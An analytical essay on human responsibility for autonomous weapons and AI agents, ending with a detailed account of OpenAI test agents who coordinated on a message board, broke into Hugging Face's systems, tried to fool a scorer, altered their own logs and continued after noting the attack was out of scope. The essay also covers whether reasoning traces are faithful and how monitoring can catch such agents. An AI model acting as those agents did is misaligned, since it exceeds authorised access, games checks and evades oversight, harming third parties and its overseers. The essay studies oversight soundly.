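5. This trust comes largely from familiarity. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with her vehicle before she can say what. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.
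6. Soldiers should therefore treat such systems as handlers treat dogs. A handler trains with her dog, learns when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash.

Wood compares autonomous weapons to dogs and answers the worry about a responsibility gap by holding the handler responsible. Wood prefers this comparison to Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, partly because children in war are much less predictable than a usable weapon would have to be.

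He does accept that explanations can reduce some risks, and that users need some technical knowledge as well as familiarity to predict what a system will do. Puscas partly supports him, reporting that few people other than machine-learning experts can understand the existing explanation tools. With one of these tools, an engineer might find a fault in a weapon that a platoon commander could not.

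The comparison with dogs is weakest after launch. A handler can usually see that her dog is nervous, but a distant weapon gives no such signs. Many of these weapons also destroy themselves when they strike, so nobody works with the same one for years. Wood could reply that copies of a weapon run the same software, so soldiers can learn about all of them by training with a few. But a software update could change every copy at once, and the soldiers' experience might no longer apply.

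Familiarity can also lead to the kind of complacency that investigators found in the Tempe crash. People can't see into each other's minds, but an officer can ask a soldier why he fired and punish him if he had no good reason.

Some systems may not yet meet even Wood's standard of reliability. The peace organisation WILPF reports that in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

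### Limits set before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood argues that a commander can control a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. She does this by limiting in advance what it could do:

- **Physical limits.** A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building.
- **Time and place.** She can choose an area and an hour in which civilians are unlikely to be present, and set the weapon to switch itself off afterwards.
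- **Target settings.** She can require several sensors to agree, for instance on a vehicle's shape, engine noise and vibration, before the weapon attacks.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it over fields only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

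Wood thinks a weapon under such limits extends the commander's will, much as a long-range shell does. If she sets the limits carelessly, she is negligent, but she hasn't lost control. He compares her to a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man can't choose where the bullets land, but he controls the gun and is to blame for how he uses it.

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over each individual attack. Wood calls this requirement a ban in disguise and points out that it would also prohibit defences that shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for a person to approve each shot. In his own argument, he assumes that commanders act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. This exclusion removes one of Matthias's reasons for expecting a responsibility gap, although a weapon that has stopped learning may still be opaque.

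To set sensible limits, though, the commander has to know that the weapon could mistake a bulldozer for a tank. In Wood's example, she can work this out from a simple explanation of how the weapon identifies tanks, since a bulldozer is also a large metal vehicle with a powerful engine. Tests could have revealed the same weakness, but only if someone had thought to include a bulldozer.

### Advance control directives

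In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks how people can be responsible for systems that act too fast for them to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in groups too large for them to supervise. She proposes an advance control directive, which would record what an autonomous system may do while out of contact. It is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

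The commander would prepare it with legal advisers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. They would run the mission in simulation, slowing down a rapid defence against cyberattacks or speeding up a long undersea patrol so that people could follow and judge each decision. They would then write down the conditions under which the system may act.

Devitt suggests that the directive should cover:

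- the system's abilities and weaknesses;
- the terrain and weather in which it can operate;
- the missions it may carry out;
- the commander's aims and the risks she accepts;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- the records the system must keep for a review afterwards.

An investigator could compare these records with the directive. The investigation could then begin with the manufacturer if the weapon attacked something the directive had ruled out, or with the commander and her advisers if the weapon did what the directive allowed.

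Devitt also makes moral responsibility depend on knowledge and control. A commander can't take on responsibility by signing a document if others have withheld important facts from her, just as a patient's directive may be invalid if her doctors misled her. Devitt therefore asks more of the weapon's suppliers than Wood does, because they have to tell the commander about its weaknesses before her signature can make her responsible. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is ever justified, it should have a directive, but she doesn't recommend any particular weapon.

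### When conditions change

An enemy has good reason to create conditions that the testers did not expect, and ordinary civilian activity can create them too. In many places farmers harvest at night, so for a few weeks of the year Wood's commander might send her anti-tank weapon over fields full of combine harvesters.

Here are some invented figures. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks 40% of the heavy farm vehicles it encounters and 0.1% of other civilian vehicles. In tests, one civilian vehicle in 500 was a heavy farm vehicle, so the share of civilian vehicles it attacked was

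(0.002 × 40%) + (0.998 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.18%.

At harvest time, one civilian vehicle in four is a heavy farm vehicle, and the share becomes

(0.25 × 40%) + (0.75 × 0.1%) ≈ 10%.

The same weapon is now more than 50 times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle it encounters. A commander who knows only that it passed its tests with an error rate of 0.18% has no warning of this, but one who knows that it identifies targets by engine and hull has good reason to ask about harvesters.

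Wood could reply that commanders are supposed to know a weapon's limitations and choose when and where to use it accordingly, and that no weapon's effects are certain. A gust of wind can carry a shell off course without depriving the gunner of control, but gunners know how wind moves a shell and can correct for it. With a neural network, nobody may know how mud, smoke or a coat of paint affects it until someone tests it. Researchers have made image-recognition networks classify a turtle as a rifle, a mistake a person would be very unlikely to make.

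Devitt herself reports much evidence that advance care directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody planned for. She warns that people who want to use autonomous systems in war should take this seriously. She also accepts that a directive may not explain behaviour that nobody designed or expected, and that it is an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

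Her proposal includes a partial safeguard. The system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and identify any differences. A cautious commander could forbid it to attack if the differences are too large. This would work well against fog or the loss of a sensor, but less well against an enemy who disguises a bus as a tank, because the sensor data would then match the directive's scenarios.

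Shorter missions also help. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours while it searches for enemy radars, and much can change on the ground in that time. If the commander limited it to 20 minutes, her information would still be fairly current when the weapon struck.

Explanations can also fail in new conditions, so they are probably most useful for deciding what to test next, as Atrey and colleagues advised for heat maps. If an explanation suggests that the weapon relies on engine noise, testers can play a recording of a tank from the back of a lorry.

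### What an explanation can do in the time available

Puscas distinguishes explanations of what a system has already done from transparency about what it is doing now. She thinks transparency is usually more valuable in combat. Explanations are useful when people have time to study them, because they help operators understand the system better for the next mission.

Explanations can make things worse during combat because they take time to read and may lead an operator to accept something she should have checked. Puscas gives the example of a display that shows an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% means. If the figure is accurate, attacking a hundred such objects would mean hitting about 13 that were not legitimate targets. She can't tell from the figure whether those are likely to be empty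 lorries or school buses.

Some operators have had ten seconds to veto a computer's decision, and too little training to use that time well. A better explanation on the screen would hardly have given them more control, but it might have left them without an excuse. Puscas worries that if a system were ever fully explainable, the operator might get all the blame for an error, since nobody can hold the machine accountable.

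Puscas's account of training partly reconciles Wood with the supporters of explanation. She says that crews need to learn which functions are autonomous, how the system's behaviour changes between environments, and where it is most likely to fail. They could learn some of this by practising, as Wood recommends, and some from explanations that they have weeks to discuss. An instructor could show a commander an unfamiliar scene, ask her to predict what the weapon would do, and then run the simulation. Repeating this with and without explanations would show whether they improve commanders' predictions. Puscas writes that researchers still have much to learn about what information to show in different kinds of operation.

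### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their diplomats have largely replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", probably because some governments found the older phrase too political.

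According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the treaty's expert group told delegates that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that can't comply.

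According to Human Rights Watch, the group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. It narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text by insisting on changes, but doesn't specify who asked for which deletion.

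An earlier draft contained a paragraph on helping users gain a "functional understanding" of these weapons. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this as a key part of meaningful human control. The paragraph is not on Human Rights Watch's list of deletions.

Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control" and "judgement" set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the text by setting the kind of limits Wood describes.

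Commanders must still follow existing law despite the deletions. A commander who launches a weapon with no idea what it might hit could still be breaching her duty to take precautions. But the 2025 wording would have given her and any later investigators a standard to cite against the people who supplied the weapon. Without it, a government can more easily give her a weapon she has no way to assess and still hold her to that duty.

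By September, 76 countries supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without committing to one. It gave the expert group two more years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The participants settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The ICRC said countries had missed an opportunity.

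The experts could restore the requirement for predictable and explainable weapons to the text during those two years. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the change.

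## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

People who run AI agents often have to set limits in advance, as a commander does with a weapon that can't be recalled, because the agents take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. In July 2026, OpenAI was putting tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the Tempe car, whose log recorded what its software had classified and planned, these agents had also written out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read what looked like their motives.

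### The intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but from 8 July many of them communicated on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board by 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

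The attacking agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. It therefore had nobody to ask about the attacker's actions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff compared evidence with Hugging Face and found the connection.

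### What records the investigators had

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to its offices for six days in all. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning trace. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in the set, although OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators sampled 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely author of six more. They estimate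 that the final records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The investigators also could not trust every entry, because some agents had altered small parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as tests.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so nobody could read them all. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They missed a large amount of data for one graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators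 had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have made the act sound too worrying.

Wijk and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### What the agents were trying to do

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could assign more than one motive to each agent.

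| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

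About 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues explain better than OpenAI's technical report why the attack went on so long. The report emphasizes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Many agents already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, and were looking for a way to fool that check. In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the report, OpenAI accepts that this belief about the scorer kept many of them going.

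The belief was false because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Investigators could find this out by asking how OpenAI had set up its scorer, much as they could check a rescue aircraft's belief about its battery against a voltage log.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, whatever reasons they gave.

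The traces also contain evidence that the agents recognized the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Agents often made such statements, but the investigators cannot say exactly how often because they looked for them in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

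Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, described the motive more mildly. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. This is compatible with the traces, since an agent can explore cautiously while using access it has noted it shouldn't have.

### Why a reasoning trace may not be faithful

A model's trace can influence its actions, because the model uses the text it has already written as input for its next step. But the network also performs calculations that never appear as words, and rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't specifically train it to write down everything that led to them. As the tests on driving models showed, a written reason can sound right but have little effect on what the system does.

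One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers repeat this with many questions and allow for switches that would have happened by chance.
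4. They read the traces of the answers that switched and count how many mention the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are well out of date, so these figures show that unfaithful reasoning traces occur, but not how common they are in 2026 models.

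The test is convincing because the researchers planted the real cause and so know what it is. But a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas it could hardly plan an attack over several days without written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that traces are more revealing when a task is too hard to do without written steps. If so, the Hugging Face traces are probably better evidence of the agents' plans than of their motives. An agent that wrote that it needed a certain file and then fetched it was probably reporting its plan. An agent that wrote that it wanted to help its peers may have been repeating a phrase that suited the conversation.

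The best test would have been to rerun some of the agents from just before they joined the attack, after telling them that the scorer did not check their method. If most of them had then submitted their flags and stopped, the stated motive would have been much more credible. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had locked away the main model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant investigators could not experimentally test the reasons the model had recorded.

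The traces were also hard to read. Wijk and colleagues often needed a lot of context to interpret a passage, and some of their published paraphrases mark the parts they were unsure about. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, so outside readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest.

By August 2026, OpenAI was using reasoning traces mainly as warnings. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A trace that leaves out part of the cause is an incomplete explanation, but it can still serve as a warning if some suspicious text appears before the harm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They may give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI used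 what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour.

### Who was responsible for what

If a person had written that an attack was unauthorised and then joined it, the note would be close to a confession, because it would show that he knew what he was doing and could have refused. The agents' notes show at most that information about the limits was available when the system chose its next action. They don't make it appropriate to blame the agents, and Sparrow's question of what it would mean to punish a machine remains open. The responsibility has to lie with people and organisations, whose parts in the incident were very different.

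OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some training tasks also rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, which may have made it more inclined to do so. OpenAI then ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, and without monitoring the agents' reasoning. It had a good reason to turn off some of those safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. But it had more precautions available than it took. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its customers' versions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

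ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The designers didn't intend this, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. The impossible tasks helped cause the incident, since an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for a way to cheat. But OpenAI decided how many agents to run and for how long, and it had trained the main model to keep trying.

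In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests, made repairs and restarted them on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

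Whoever was on call on 27 June had some knowledge of what the agents were doing and could at least have recommended a halt. Their share of the blame is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published what the staff could see that day, whether they knew about the May observations, or who had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. If they were, much of the responsibility for the bad advice belongs to the managers who wrote the rules.

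The agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Those weaknesses contributed to the attack, but that is no reason to blame the company for it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and did not know it was running. It detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected its own agents to the attack.

OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that the incident "should never have occurred", that its models' behaviour fell well short of what it wanted, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The corresponding sentence in the technical report has "could" instead of "should". With that wording, OpenAI admits only that an earlier response was possible, not that it failed to do something required.

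Neither wording settles who is liable. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company can be negligent without malice, so his statement leaves open whether OpenAI owes anyone compensation.

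The independent inquiry can't settle the matter either, because its agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour but excluded how training had produced it, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded. The account of what OpenAI's staff and managers did comes from OpenAI itself, with help from advisers it had hired. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

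OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the inquiry's published report, though Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. They add that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their findings.

### What people owe when they cannot review each action

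In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) ask what oversight can mean when an agent takes a long series of small actions. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour from students, colleagues and journalists. If she approves every reply, she saves no time. If she only reviews general patterns now and then, the agent may have told a journalist about unpublished results before she checks.

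They propose that she oversee the agent mainly before and after it acts:

1. **Specification.** She writes down the rules, values and limits the agent must follow, and the conditions in which it has to stop or ask her. Baum and colleagues call this a normative agenda.
2. **Action.** The agent works within the agenda. She intervenes only when one of those conditions occurs.
3. **Inspection.** She reviews the logs and the agent's justifications, and corrects the agenda before the next round.

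The agenda has to include purposes that a human assistant would pick up from colleagues, such as maintaining good relations with the group's collaborators. An agent could answer each message accurately and still damage those relations, because no single reply required it to consider them. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues think a similar conversation with an AI agent doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change, so people have to state such purposes explicitly and check afterwards whether the agent respected them.

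They argue that someone in this position has a duty to set the agenda properly, and afterwards bears what they call strict moral answerability. If the agent causes harm, she owes those affected an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this answerability would fill a gap in moral accountability without settling whether anyone was culpable.

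On this view, OpenAI owes Hugging Face an explanation even if every member of its staff acted reasonably. That seems right, since OpenAI chose to run the test and Hugging Face had no say in it. But an organisation could meet such a duty too easily by publishing a long report and changing nothing. It could also assign the duty to a junior employee with no real power over the agenda. Baum and colleagues try to exclude the second case by asking whether a person actually occupies the overseer's position or holds it in name only.

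Failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection each point to a different place to look for responsibility. At least three of these seem to fit the OpenAI case. The instructions limited agents to the intended weakness but seem to have given those with impossible tasks no acceptable way to give up, which is a failure of specification. Some agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on anyway, a failure of compliance that clearer wording would probably not have prevented. OpenAI then restarted the tests in July before its leaders understood what the agents had done in June, which was a failure of inspection.

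The failure of compliance is the hardest for anticipatory oversight to deal with. A person who sets limits for an agent that may ignore them also has to test whether the agent keeps to them, restrict what it can reach if it doesn't, and make sure someone can stop it in time.

OpenAI's new procedure includes a condition of this kind. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Half an hour is far too short to work out why hundreds of agents are doing something, but staff don't have to know why before pausing them.
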